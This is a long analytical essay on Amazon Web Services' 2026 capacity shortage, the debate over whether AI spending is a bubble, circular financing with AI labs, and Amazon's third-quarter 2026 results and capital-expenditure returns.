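Limited supply can lose AWS customers as well as delay sales. A company that needs computing in January and can't get it from AWS until August may sign with a rival. AWS argues that customers like to run AI next to their data, which would favor the rival once the company's data is there.

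AWS seems to have been losing market share. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud market, estimated that worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure grew by 43% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while AWS grew by 36.7%. According to Fierce Network, Synergy also found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together still had 67% of the market, but that neoclouds, newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips, were catching up quickly.

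AWS's two big rivals have also been growing fast. Millward's October report links to a CRN story whose headline puts Google Cloud's sales growth at 103%, with its chief executive describing "extraordinary demand" for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Growing that fast is easier for Google because its cloud business is smaller than AWS, but it has evidently found a lot of capacity to double its sales in a year. Google has also started offering TPUs to some customers for use in their own data centers, which lets it sell computing without building the space for it.

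Patel's remark that Microsoft had also run out of ordinary processors points to a shortage like Amazon's. Neither his remark nor Google's talk of demand is as specific as Jassy's claim, which covers three years. But along with the InfoQ reports, they suggest that customers AWS turns away may not easily get the same thing from another provider. A shortage that affects all providers protects AWS from losing customers, but it also makes being sold out less impressive.

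AWS could ease its shortage somewhat by renting space and chips from other companies. On the October call, Jassy said that cloud providers that rely on neoclouds earn an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than those that lease data centers for the long term. AWS owns most of its capacity or holds it on long leases. This is a sensible way to protect profits, but it means AWS is short of capacity at a cost it is willing to pay, which is a less severe shortage than if there were no more capacity to buy.

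Jassy also said on that call that AWS's long-term returns don't depend on scarce supply. Investors can't really test that claim while supply is scarce. If AWS and its rivals catch up with demand at about the same time, rental prices will probably fall, and customers who signed five-year contracts in 2026 could pay more than companies that waited.

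## The claim in the argument over an AI bubble

If cloud companies keep building after they catch up with demand, they will have more computing capacity than customers want to rent. This is one of the things people mean when they call AI a bubble, and Jassy's statement bears on it more directly than on the other meanings.

Jassy had already addressed the public debate over AI in his April shareholder letter. In the part Amazon published on its website, he considered whether AI was over-hyped, whether it was in a bubble, and whether its margins and returns would be attractive. His answers, at least for Amazon, were "no, no, and yes". The Daily Upside, a financial newsletter, commented, "Of course, he has to say that." His October claim about sold-out years is harder to dismiss, because whether customers have signed contracts is a matter of fact.

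### What people mean by a bubble

Some people who call AI a bubble mean that investors are paying more for shares in AI companies than future profits will justify. Others mean that companies are building too much capacity, so that some of it will stand idle or rent for less than it cost. Still others think demand is inflated because AI labs pay for computing with investors' money and would buy much less if they could spend only what they earn.

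A market can have one of these problems without the others. Suppose a lab raises $10 billion from investors and spends it all on cloud servers that it keeps busy day and night. Nobody has built too much, and the cloud company's shares may even be cheap. But if the lab's own customers pay it only $2 billion, most of that demand will vanish when investors stop funding it.

Other arguments about bubbles relate to the claim more loosely. On The a16z Show, a speaker took comfort from talk of a bubble, reasoning that one forms only after people have stopped suspecting it. By that reasoning, a statement like Jassy's is reassuring only while some people still doubt it. Ben Thompson argued in *Frothiness and the Future* that bubbles do severe harm when they burst but that their benefits are "what drives humanity forward". Someone who agrees could call AI a bubble and still want Amazon to build.

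### The claim as a rebuttal

Jörg Meyer used Jassy's statement most directly. In his headline for Traderzeitung on 26 October, he wrote that Jassy had delivered the *Gegenbeweis*, or counter-evidence, to fears of an AI bubble. He cited the bookings for all three years, along with Jassy's forecast about existing business software and the short payback period for servers.

The bookings are decent evidence that AWS isn't building too much for the next two years. The payback period matters for whether that investment is profitable, but it assumes that customers pay. The argument about business software is a forecast, so it will mostly reassure people who already agree with it. None of these reasons bears much on whether AI shares are overpriced, which is presumably what a trader most wants to know.

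Ben Horowitz, who interviewed Jassy for the podcast, used similar information even before the episode came out. 鲍, in *AI泡沫破了吗？*, translates a discussion on the *All-In* podcast of 17 October, in which Horowitz said he had spoken to Jassy the day before. Jassy had told him that Amazon was short of everything and that supply might not recover until the end of 2028. (They may have been recording the a16z interview that day, since it also mentions the trouble in CoreWeave's debt that the *All-In* panel was discussing.)

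Horowitz contrasted this with the dot-com bubble. In the late 1990s, he said, companies borrowed heavily to build internet capacity before enough consumers had broadband to use it. Weak demand ended that bubble, and he sees no lack of demand for AI. He also said that AI chips now last six to eight years instead of three to five, which helps their owners.

But Horowitz told another story from those years that complicates the comparison. His early cloud company, Loudcloud, paid $15 per megabit in 1999, when bandwidth was so scarce that buyers had to sign three-year contracts. By 2001, the price had fallen 97%, to 50 cents. He said anyone who had borrowed to buy bandwidth was finished.

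In 1999, bandwidth sellers had a scarce product, high prices and customers who had signed for years ahead, much like AWS in 2026. Horowitz told the story to explain why his firm doesn't invest in neoclouds, and he didn't apply it to Amazon, but it shows that a shortage with long contracts can come just before a glut. Such contracts favor AWS if prices collapse, because customers still owe the old price, but only if those customers can keep paying.

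His colleague Martin Casado had argued in January that AI wasn't a bubble because there was no spare supply. According to the summary of The a16z Show's *Martin Casado on the Demand Forces Behind AI* (2026), he said companies were paying for real productivity gains and that regulation was the main limit on building. He was speaking of AI in general, nine months before Jassy's statement. Checking for idle capacity is sensible, and the complaints in InfoQ's report suggest that there was still little of it in the autumn. But this test only covers existing machines, and the worry about overbuilding is mostly about those that AWS and its rivals will switch on in 2027 and 2028.

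Thompson also seems to have found Jassy persuasive. In a summary of a Stratechery issue on Google's and Amazon's earnings, he credited Jassy with explaining why both companies' capital expenditure was justifiable.

Horowitz's argument is weaker on share prices. In an earlier episode of The a16z Show about AI generally, he said that valuations had risen as never before but that "we've never seen demand rise like this either". Rising demand is a reason for prices to go up, but it doesn't show how much they should go up. If demand tripled and share prices rose tenfold, both his statements would be true, and the shares could still be far too expensive.

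### Zitron's case that the demand is the bubble

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, set out the fullest version of the opposite view in *The AI Demand Bubble*. He published the essay on 4 August 2026, five days after Amazon's July earnings call and eleven weeks before the podcast, so he was arguing against the earlier version of Jassy's claim. The stronger October wording doesn't refute him, because his argument doesn't depend on denying any bookings.

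Zitron's argument starts with which customers Amazon's AI revenue comes from. Amazon doesn't publish that breakdown, so he relies on estimates by Ross Sandler, an analyst at the bank Barclays. The figures below for other customers in 2027 and 2028 are the estimated totals minus revenue from the two labs.

| AWS's AI revenue (estimates) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other customers | The two labs' share |
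|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $14.1 billion | $9 billion | $8.5 billion | 73% |
| 2027 | $25.3 billion | $15 billion | about $15 billion | 73% |
| 2028 | $35.8 billion | $20 billion | about $19 billion | 75% |

Zitron argues that neither lab can pay these bills from its own earnings. He points out that Anthropic had to raise $95 billion in six months. Some of the labs' money also comes from the cloud companies themselves.

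He then argues that if many companies badly wanted AI computing, the analysts would expect some of them to spend billions of dollars on it, but the analysts don't name any at AWS besides the labs. Without the labs, AWS would earn $8.5 billion from AI in 2026, while Amazon plans to spend $220 billion. He concludes that the cloud companies are probably overbuilding by hundreds of billions of dollars, and predicts that within a year or two they will have to restate revenue, cut their backlogs and admit that they overbuilt.

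The backlog doesn't reassure him either. By his count, at least $238 billion, or 48%, of the $496 billion backlog that AWS reported in July came from OpenAI and Anthropic. He adds that outsiders don't get a breakdown of the terms on which customers can cancel or change their contracts. He also rejects the idea that a bust would leave something useful behind. He says the chips will cost as much to run in five years as they do now, and half-built data centers will cost as much to finish.

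### How well the argument holds up

Zitron has good evidence that AWS's AI revenue is concentrated in the two labs, though their exact share is uncertain. Just before publishing, he found a second set of estimates, by Stephen Ju of the bank UBS, and added them in a note. Ju estimates that the two labs will account for 59% of AWS's AI revenue in 2026 and 55% in 2027, with the rest coming from Bedrock. Zitron says this doesn't change his view, because much of what Bedrock sells is access to the labs' models.

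That disagreement is about what to count. Suppose a bank pays AWS to use Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Zitron is right to count that payment on Anthropic's side when estimating how much AWS would lose if Anthropic collapsed. But the bank also wants AI enough to pay for it out of its own earnings, which makes it the sort of customer he says is missing. His conclusion that demand barely exists depends on treating such payments only as Anthropic's business and not as demand from customers like the bank.

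Sandler's figures also suggest that other customers are growing quickly. They imply that these customers brought AWS about $4 billion of AI revenue in 2025, and he expects their spending to roughly double in 2026 and more than quadruple by 2028. The labs have been growing even faster, so their share rose from somewhat under 60% to 73%. Zitron calls AI demand a mirage in Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie*. He anticipates the reply that the gap between AI revenue and spending is narrowing, but dismisses it because the sums are still tiny next to Amazon's budget. The sums are small, but revenue that doubles in a year reflects real demand.

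In *Don't Look Up*, another piece for Where's Your Ed At, Zitron writes that only Anthropic and OpenAI spend more than $500 million a year on AI computing, leaving aside Meta and cloud companies that buy on the labs' behalf. If that's right, AWS's other $8.5 billion must come from at least 17 customers, and probably thousands. That revenue is small, but it doesn't depend on any one company.

The weakest step is his claim that the two labs account for the vast majority of the growth at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure. For AWS, the estimates he uses don't support this. AWS's revenue in the second and third quarters of 2026 was about $24 billion higher than in the same quarters of 2025. In Sandler's figures, the labs' spending rises by about $18 billion over the whole year, so the labs probably account for less than half of AWS's growth. They may also rent ordinary servers that Amazon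 doesn't count as AI, which would raise their share somewhat.

Comparing one year's revenue with one year's capital expenditure is also harsh on a company building this fast. Much of the $220 billion pays for long-lived buildings, or for capacity that won't bring in revenue until 2027 or later. A fairer test would compare the spending with what the equipment earns over its life, but nobody outside Amazon has those figures.

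AWS's backlog has risen so far, but this is only weak evidence against Zitron's prediction. He gave the companies a year or two, and a backlog can keep rising until a large customer fails. Zitron also has a financial interest in the argument, since he sells subscriptions to a newsletter about the bubble.

### Money that comes back

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. Here, Amazon pays cash for shares in a lab, and the lab signs a contract for AWS capacity. The contract goes into the backlog, Jassy can say that he has sold more of AWS's 2028 capacity, and Amazon can cite the bookings when it asks shareholders to accept more building. The bookings may then reflect money the lab has raised rather than earned.

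The accounting makes this look better than it is. Amazon records the investment as an asset, not a cost, and counts the lab's payments to AWS as revenue. If the lab's shares gain value, Amazon can report the gain as profit too. Zitron complains that gains on the Anthropic stake inflated the $53.4 billion profit that Amazon had just announced.

Amazon's recent investments could be funding much of OpenAI's spending on AWS, but the share looks much smaller for Anthropic. Zitron puts Amazon's investment in OpenAI at $50 billion, which is more than the $44 billion that Sandler expects OpenAI to spend on AWS's AI services from 2026 to 2028. Amazon contributed $5 billion of the $95 billion that Zitron says Anthropic raised, and that $5 billion would cover only about a third of Anthropic's estimated AWS bill for 2026. These comparisons give upper limits on the spending Amazon could be funding, because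 nobody can trace how much of its investment goes to AWS.

Even a lab that takes no money from Amazon, though, may be paying its AWS bill with other investors' money. That isn't circular, and those investors may know what they are doing, but AWS then depends on their willingness to keep funding the lab. People who object to circular financing often have this wider problem in mind too, and it remains even if the loop between Amazon and Anthropic is small.

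### Jassy's answer and other replies

The podcast's hosts put the objection to Jassy, asking why Amazon both invested in the labs and supplied them. In 虎嗅网's edited text, he praised both companies' engineers and record growth, then gave three reasons. First, he was sure that AI was a profound shift. Second, he didn't expect one company to take the whole model market, and he thought both labs would be among the winners. Third, Amazon invested only where there was deep technical cooperation. Anthropic has long worked with AWS through Bedrock and Trainium, and OpenAI has put its models on Bedrock and committed to buying several gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

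These are reasonable grounds for wanting a stake in both labs, but they don't show whether the labs could pay for the capacity without investors. The technical cooperation could strengthen the critics' suspicion, because it ties Amazon's investment to the purchase of its own chips. Jassy might reply that Amazon wants this tie because other customers will trust Trainium if the best labs use it, which would give Amazon an advantage that its rivals can't easily copy.

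A better reply is that the labs' own customers are paying them a great deal. According to 鲍, figures leaked from an investor day put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, more than Sandler expected the company to spend at AWS in all of 2026. They also showed an adjusted operating margin of 11% and positive free cash flow. However, Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, showed an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion.

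That is a loss of about 3% of revenue, which hardly fits a company that can't pay its bills without what Zitron called a "near-infinite flow of venture capital or debt". At least for Anthropic, his argument is less convincing now than it was in August. Writing about Anthropic's share offering in Stratechery, Thompson called the core business "very profitable" but warned that competition might reduce the profits and that investors faced endless dilution as the company kept issuing new shares. Even in this fairly favorable view, Anthropic continues to need investors' money.

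Amazon's defenders can also point to the value of its stake in Anthropic. Zitron argues in *AI's Circular Psychosis*, on Where's Your Ed At, that the gain exists only on paper, that Amazon couldn't sell so large a stake all at once, and that even $200 billion would be less than it spends on building. The stake is also an unreliable safety net, because Amazon would need the money most if Anthropic stopped paying for its capacity, and in that case the shares would probably have lost most of their value.

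### Full order books and borrowed money

A company can have plenty of signed contracts and still worry its lenders, as CoreWeave did. In the week before the *All-In* discussion, the yield on some of its debt rose to about 15%. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the price of insuring the debt implied about a 55% chance of default within five years.

Palihapitiya explained that CoreWeave sells computing on long contracts at fixed prices and borrows to buy the chips it needs to deliver, so when interest rates rise, its costs rise but its prices don't. It had about $35 billion of debt and needed to raise roughly $35 billion more to fulfill contracts it had already signed. Three customers also provide 75% of its revenue. Palihapitiya didn't think the company was in real danger and expected it to sort out its financing within a month. But he warned that if the interest rate on ten-year US government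 debt reached 6%, every business of this kind would be in difficulty, however well AI was doing.

David Sacks, who used to run AI and crypto policy at the White House, was less worried. CoreWeave says it recovers its costs in two and a half years on contracts that typically last five, and he couldn't see how such companies would lose as long as that was true. He would get nervous if the payback period started getting longer. Horowitz said that a bad enough debt position can destroy anyone.

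Amazon is much safer than CoreWeave because it has large profitable businesses outside AI and can borrow more cheaply. Still, full order books can add to a cloud company's risk, because signing more contracts increases the amount it has to build, and it has to borrow if its cash flow doesn't cover the building.

The Bank of England issued a similar warning in late November, though about the whole sector rather than Jassy's remarks. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made it more likely that stress in one area would spread. So newsletter writers aren't the only ones worried about circular financing, although the Bank didn't endorse Zitron's conclusion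 that the demand is missing.

### Which bubbles a full order book counts against

Jassy's claim is good evidence against the charge that AWS is building too much for the next two years. It's weaker evidence about the industry, because the same customers have signed with several cloud companies. Suppose a hypothetical lab expects to have $100 billion a year to spend and promises $40 billion a year to each of four providers. All four can truthfully say they have sold their capacity, but the lab has promised $160 billion a year and can't pay them all even if its forecast comes true.

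Zitron thinks something like this is already happening. He argues that even if OpenAI and Anthropic each had a run rate of $100 billion, they couldn't cover their commitments to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. *AI's Circular Psychosis*, in Where's Your Ed At, cites a count by The Information that attributes $748 billion of the cloud companies' backlog to the two labs, about half of the total. Many of the contracts run for years, so the labs don't need all that money soon. But a sold-out year at one provider can't show whether the industry is overbuilding, because that depends on how the labs' total commitments compare with what they are likely to earn.

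If investors are funding the demand, an outsider can learn very little from a full order book. A contract that a lab will pay for out of its next funding round looks the same in the backlog as one that an insurer will pay for out of its premiums. Easy funding also leads labs to book more capacity. Both Horowitz and Zitron would therefore expect AWS to be sold out in late 2026, so the sellout does little to show which of them is right.

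Jassy's claim has even less bearing on share prices. The Bank of England thought they looked "stretched" on some measures even after recent falls, and that they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect. If investors expect AWS to grow 40% a year for ten years and it grows 25%, Amazon's shares can fall a long way even if every server is rented.

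## Investors who accept the demand but doubt the return

Some investors accept that Amazon has sold its AWS capacity, and often that demand will last, but doubt that Amazon will earn enough on what it is spending. Capacity can sell out and still be a poor investment if it cost too much to build or is priced too low. These investors mostly voiced this doubt after the 29 October results and weren't answering the podcast directly.

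### The share price after 23 October

On the day of the podcast, Amazon's shares were well below their 52-week high, even though AWS had just had its fastest growth in 18 quarters. Jadeja (2026), in *Prediction*, described how the shares could reach $500 by 2030, roughly double the price at the time, but only if one part of the business performed exceptionally well.

The first large share-price move that reporters explained came six days later, on 29 October, when Amazon published its results and its shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported for the Associated Press that investors were focusing on Amazon's core operations and worrying about how much cash it was burning.

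*Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (ABC News, 2026), an earlier version of the AP story, reports that the shares were already down more than 6% before Amazon's executives spoke to analysts. So most of the fall was a reaction to the written results, and Jassy's remark on the call that spending would rise again in 2027 can explain only a small part of it.

*77 Milliarden für KI* (2026), a German report, attributes the fall in the shares to AI spending and a cautious Christmas forecast. It says the shares had recovered half of the loss by the next day.

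Amazon's shares fell another 5.55% on 5 November, erasing about $155 billion of market value. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Amazon Drops 5.5%, Erasing Around $155 Billion in One Session* (2026) described broad, sustained selling but gave no reason. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell nearly 5% the same day, so the drop may have had little to do with Amazon.

The percentages are more reliable than the dollar prices. Dolphin Research put the shares at about $224 after hours on 29 October, while 24/7 Wall St. reported that they opened at $271.68 a week later. That would be a 21% rise, so one of the prices is probably wrong.

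### What Amazon reported

Amazon reported AWS revenue of $46.0 billion for the third quarter, up 39.3% from a year earlier, and forecast growth of over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. AWS's operating profit rose 56% to $17.8 billion, 63% of Amazon's total.

*Amazon's stock drops* (MarketWatch, 2026) and *Despite cloud boom, Amazon's stock falls on disappointing earnings and revenue miss* (Wheatley, 2026) compared Amazon's results with analysts' expectations.

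| Third quarter of 2026 | Reported | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| AWS revenue growth | 39.3% | 38% |
| Operating profit | $28.1 billion | $26.2 billion |
| Total revenue | $201.9 billion | $202.2 billion |
| Earnings per share | $1.89 | $1.97 |
| Advertising growth | 12% | 18% |
| Capital expenditure | $77.3 billion | $58.7 billion |

The widely noted shortfall in earnings per share is a poor reason to doubt the return on data centers, because operating profit was higher than analysts expected. The eight-cent shortfall, about $0.9 billion in total, presumably came from items below operating profit, such as tax, interest or changes in the value of investments. Net profit fell from a year earlier mainly because Amazon had recorded a $9.5 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the third quarter of 2025.

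If interest on new debt explains part of the shortfall, the building program has started to reduce earnings in a way that AWS's own profit doesn't show.

### Cloud growth that was good but not good enough

AWS grew faster than the consensus, the average of analysts' published forecasts, but the funds that own the shares often expect more. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, wrote that institutional investors had wanted growth above 40%, and he called the quarter's results "mostly weak", according to MarketWatch.

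Dolphin put investors' expectations higher, saying they generally wanted about 43%, within a range of 42% to 44%, and an AWS operating margin of about 40%. The actual margin was 38.7%. It had been higher in the second quarter, but Dolphin attributed that to a one-time gain of about $600 million on energy contracts. Without the gain, the second-quarter margin would have been 38.1%, and the third-quarter figure would have been an improvement.

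In dollars, these gaps are small. AWS had about $33 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025, so it needed only another $0.2 billion in revenue to reach 40% growth and another $1.2 billion to reach 43%. AWS has sold nearly everything it can install, so the missing revenue had more to do with when new capacity arrived than with demand. It's also a little inconsistent to want AWS to grow faster and Amazon to spend less, since AWS would have needed more machines sooner to reach 43%.

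Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on Jefferies' trading desk, called the forecast for 2027 and 2028 "a bright spot" and said that cloud giants almost never give multi-year outlooks. He thought growth could exceed 40%, especially if Amazon counts sales of its Trainium chips outside AWS.

But the forecast added little to expected revenue. According to Dolphin, the large banks already expected about 40% growth in 2027 and about 35% in 2028. Raising only the second figure to 40% adds less than 4% to AWS's revenue in 2028. Investors could also have guessed from Jassy's July and October remarks about sold-out years that AWS would keep growing quickly. The forecast usefully put a number on that growth, but investors were less sure about the cost.

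### The cash

Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash in the twelve months to the end of September, 29% more than in the previous twelve. Its net spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion over the same period, to about $211 billion. Free cash flow therefore fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. It had been minus $7.6 billion at the end of June, so most of the decline came in the third quarter.

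Reports differ on how much Amazon spent in that quarter. Wheatley and Dolphin put capital expenditure at $77.3 billion, while 鲍 put it at $75.9 billion. Both figures can be right. When Amazon calculates free cash flow, it counts purchases of property and equipment after subtracting what it receives from sales of property and from incentives. Dolphin's own figures for the quarter are operating cash flow of $42.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $33.5 billion, which imply net spending of $75.9 billion. The larger figure appears to be the amount before the subtraction. (The $42.4 billion of operating cash flow in the quarter has nothing to do with the $42.4 billion outflow over twelve months. The two just happen to match.)

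On either figure, Amazon spent far more than analysts expected, but Brian Olsavsky, its chief financial officer, kept the plan for 2026 at about $220 billion. Dolphin calculated that this leaves about $49 billion for the fourth quarter, when analysts had expected roughly $65 billion. That reduction of about $16 billion offsets most of the roughly $19 billion by which Amazon exceeded expectations in the third quarter, so most of the surprise was about timing. Dolphin guessed that payment schedules and higher hardware prices caused the surprise.

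How much Amazon will spend in 2027 is a more serious worry. Jassy said on the call that it would spend meaningfully more than in 2026, but he gave no figure. The $220 billion for 2026 is already well above the $128 billion Amazon spent in 2025, though the 2026 total also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites.

Other companies' results had made investors more nervous. The evening before Amazon reported, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had reported weaker growth than analysts expected and a larger cash outflow, and its shares fell sharply the next day. Microsoft had cut its spending forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion that week. Wheatley took the cut as one of several signs that the surge in spending might be peaking. If it is, Amazon's plan for a larger budget stands out more.

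### Retail and advertising

Amazon's shares would probably have fallen less if investors had doubted only the cloud business. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) named weaker advertising and AI spending as the main worries. Advertising matters to the return on AI because its profits help pay for the data centers until payments from AWS's customers cover them.

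Some of the weakness came from the timing of Prime Day, Amazon's big annual sale, which fell in the third quarter in 2025 but which Amazon moved to the second quarter in most large countries in 2026. Without the move, total revenue would have grown by about 16% instead of 12%.

Adding the second and third quarters together removes most of this effect. Dolphin did so for retail and found that Amazon's North American sales grew by about 11%, against 8.3% for all American retail outside physical stores, so Amazon was still gaining market share. The same calculation for advertising gives growth of about 18%, using second-quarter figures from Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July call. That is respectable, but below the growth of more than 20% in several earlier quarters. The calendar therefore explains most of the retail slowdown but only part of the advertising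 slowdown.

Dolphin thinks Amazon's advertising growth may stay in the teens. Sellers on Amazon already pay so much in commissions, delivery fees and advertising that they have little room to pay more, and AI assistants let shoppers skip the pages where the ads appear. Emily Collins, a research director at Forrester, called the effect of AI agents on advertising an open question for all of Big Tech. Jassy said on the call that few customers were shopping through AI assistants yet. If Dolphin is right, though, AI is helping AWS but hurting advertising, so AWS's growth overstates what shareholders gain from AI.

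Amazon forecast operating profit of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion for the holiday quarter, which Herrera described as lower than analysts had predicted. Dolphin looked only at the top of the range, because Amazon usually beats its forecasts, and found it slightly above the consensus but below the $34 billion to $35 billion that funds wanted.

It's impossible to say how much of the 7% each cause explains, because investors learned about most of them at the same time. The reaction in July suggests that spending alone wouldn't have caused it. That month, Amazon raised its 2026 budget by $20 billion, and analysts at the investment bank William Blair wrote that the market would probably take the increase better than people had feared, given AWS's growth and high margins. Fortune found investors enthusiastic. Three months later, the budget was the same and AWS was growing faster, but the cash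 outflow was much larger and the rest of the company looked weaker.

### Jassy's defense

Jassy defends the spending by treating the buildings and the equipment inside them as two separate investments. He made this argument most fully on the July call, which Statementdog transcribes, and 叶 reports a shorter version from the podcast.

Amazon orders the equipment only months ahead. It breaks even in a little less than three years and lasts at least five or six. Since most AI contracts run for at least five years, the two or three years after the equipment breaks even should bring in a lot of cash.

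The building should outlast five or six generations of servers. Jassy expects every generation after the first to earn a better return, because Amazon won't have to pay for the building again.

He also said that Amazon had been through this before, in the early years of cloud computing, though demand grew more slowly then. By his account, AI margins and returns in July were slightly ahead of those of the older cloud business at the same stage. On the October call, he said AI margins were improving much faster than the older business's had, despite the cost of memory and heavy depreciation (the accounting charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its life).

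AWS's profits give this some support, because a 38.7% operating margin is hard to reach if a fast-growing part of the business loses money. But Amazon doesn't publish a margin for AI. AWS's margin also looks better while Amazon is building quickly, since depreciation on a data center starts only when it opens.

### What $100 of servers brings in

Much of Jassy's argument depends on the length of the contract. For example, if Amazon buys $100 of servers and earns that back evenly over exactly three years, the servers bring in about $33 a year after running costs.

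| If the customer pays for | Total receipts | Gain or loss on $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $67 | −$33 |
| 3 years | $100 | $0 |
| 5 years | $167 | +$67 |
| 6 years | $200 | +$100 |

A customer who completes a five-year contract gives Amazon a return of about 20% a year. One who stops after two years leaves Amazon $33 short of recovering its investment. If Amazon immediately finds another customer at the same price, it loses nothing. If the new customer pays only half as much for the remaining three years, Amazon collects $117 in total and its return drops to about 6% a year. It could have earned nearly as much with far less risk.

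The sold-out claim doesn't settle whether AWS will earn its return, because a five-year contract is worth $167 only if the customer can pay for all five years. If many customers stop paying at the same time, AWS will be looking for new ones just when other providers are too.

The example also assumes that AWS knows what the servers will cost. It has signed some contracts for 2028 capacity well before it will buy the equipment, and memory prices are rising. If the same servers cost $120 by then and the rent stays at $33 a year, AWS takes 3.6 years to recover its money, and its gain over five years falls from $67 to $47. According to Statementdog's summary of the July call, management replied that long contracts account for changes in cost and that new ones will reflect higher component prices. AWS hasn't said publicly how much of an increase it can pass on under the contracts it has already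 signed.

### Buildings, interest and tax

The largest cost the $100 leaves out is the building. *Big Tech ROIC Analysis*, an investment newsletter by beelicapital, assumes that about a third of the spending goes on data centers and two-thirds on chips and networking equipment. On that split, $100 of servers needs $50 of building. The first five-year contract then brings in $167, which covers the $150 spent on the building and servers with little to spare.

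Later generations of servers would be much more profitable. Six generations in one building would cost $650, including the building, and bring in $1,000. But most of that gain would come from contracts that customers won't sign until the 2030s or later, at rents nobody knows. It isn't clear whether Jassy's three-year break-even already includes some of the building's cost, though he said it applied to servers and networking equipment.

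beelicapital makes a similar calculation in terms of annual returns. With a three-year payback and a six-year life, it gets about 25% a year. It then allows for the time between paying for things and using them, which it puts at six months for chips, two years for buildings and about one year on average, and the return falls to 18%. That is before tax, which would bring it closer to the 10% to 15% that the newsletter considers a reasonable requirement for Amazon.

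Its method probably has two errors that partly cancel out. It applies the three-year payback to the buildings as well, which is more than Jassy promised, but it also treats them as worthless after six years, when they should have more than 20 years left. The result is still a useful rough guide, and it suggests that the investment is decent if everything goes to plan and that a year of delay lowers the return by several percentage points.

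Interest matters less than a customer leaving early. If Amazon borrowed the $100 at 5% (an illustrative rate) and used the rent to repay it, interest would add about $11 and delay the payback by four months.

Outsiders can check the three-year figure only roughly. AWS's run rate rose by about $52 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's capital expenditure for 2025 was $128 billion, which the new revenue would cover in about two and a half years if the machines cost nothing to run. Including running costs would lengthen that period, while excluding the buildings and warehouses, which Jassy's figure doesn't cover, would shorten it. His figure is plausible, but this calculation is too imprecise to distinguish three years from four.

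btw.media, a technology news site, made the general point after the July results. Amazon's spending can pay off if capacity fills quickly at good prices, but not if the equipment is underused, goes out of date early or needs more investment in power than expected. It added that the results identify the bet without giving a schedule for the return.

### Why good investments can produce bad cash flow

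Jassy said in July that Amazon would have weak free cash flow for as long as it was building so many data centers at once. The same example shows why this is a fair point. In the table below, a company buys $100 of servers in the first year, increases its purchases by 50% in each of the next two years, and then stops increasing them. Each server starts to bring in money the year after the company buys it.

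| Year | Servers bought | Receipts | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| 2 | $150 | $33 | −$117 |
| 3 | $225 | $83 | −$142 |
| 4 | $225 | $158 | −$67 |
| 5 | $225 | $233 | +$8 |
| 6 | $225 | $308 | +$83 |

Each server earns the same good return, yet cash flow worsens for three years and turns positive only in the fifth. Amazon's net spending on property and equipment rose even faster, by about 82% in the twelve months to September. A large outflow is therefore to be expected whether the investments are good or bad, and investors who sold because of it alone were relying on weak evidence.

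But the same reasoning makes Jassy's claim hard to test. As long as Amazon keeps increasing its spending, it can explain each year's outflow by pointing to the next year's growth. Jassy said in July that revenue growth would outpace the growth in spending "at some point", without giving a date. In the example, the first three years would look the same if every customer were going to leave after two years of paying. An investor has to either wait for spending to level off or trust the company's figures.

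### Paying for 2027

Amazon also has to fund this spending in the meantime. According to Dolphin, investors expected before the results that Amazon would spend $325 billion to $350 billion in 2027, about 50% to 60% more than in 2026. Analysts expected its operations to bring in about $247 billion. Dolphin estimates the gap at $80 billion to $100 billion, or 70% to 90% of the roughly $114 billion Amazon held in cash and marketable securities at the end of September.

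Amazon took on about $115 billion of new long-term debt in the first nine months of 2026 and ended September with about $173 billion. Dolphin considers more large bond sales in 2027 almost unavoidable.

Jassy said on the October call that Amazon could afford the plan, and he is very likely right. AWS alone made $17.8 billion of operating profit in three months. The risk for shareholders is that Amazon borrows to build assets that earn 6% when shareholders were counting on 20%, which would hurt the share price long before it troubled the lenders. Dolphin complained that management hadn't put a number on the return.

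### Opinion by late November

Commentators repeatedly discussed cash flow. Jadeja's *Amazon Just Delivered a Record-Breaking Quarter* (6 November 2026) says investors cared less about Amazon's record 13.9% operating margin than about one number in its cash flow statement.

Analysts at banks and brokers were much more optimistic about Amazon than its share price suggested. By 18 November, 59 of them rated the shares a buy, according to *59 Analysts Rate Amazon a Buy. Here's Where the Stock Could Go* (Jadeja, 2026), which named spending as the obstacle to a much higher price. On 26 November, Jadeja's *Amazon Has 59 Buy Ratings and Not a Single Sell* (2026) described a stock that "keeps stalling" while AWS accelerates.

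The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because banks seldom tell clients to sell a company this large. A favorable rating is also compatible with doubt about the return, since an analyst can expect the shares to rise over the next year and still be unsure what a data center will earn in 2033.

Dolphin called the results more negative than positive, yet valued the company at about $312 a share, 39% above the after-hours price it cited. That valuation priced AWS at 30 times its expected after-tax operating profit for 2027 and the retail business at 20 times. By Dolphin's calculation, investors were paying only about 22 and 14 times, respectively. Those lower multiples roughly reflect doubt about the return, which Dolphin expected to last for as long as attention stayed on spending.

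## Who bought the capacity and whether they can pay

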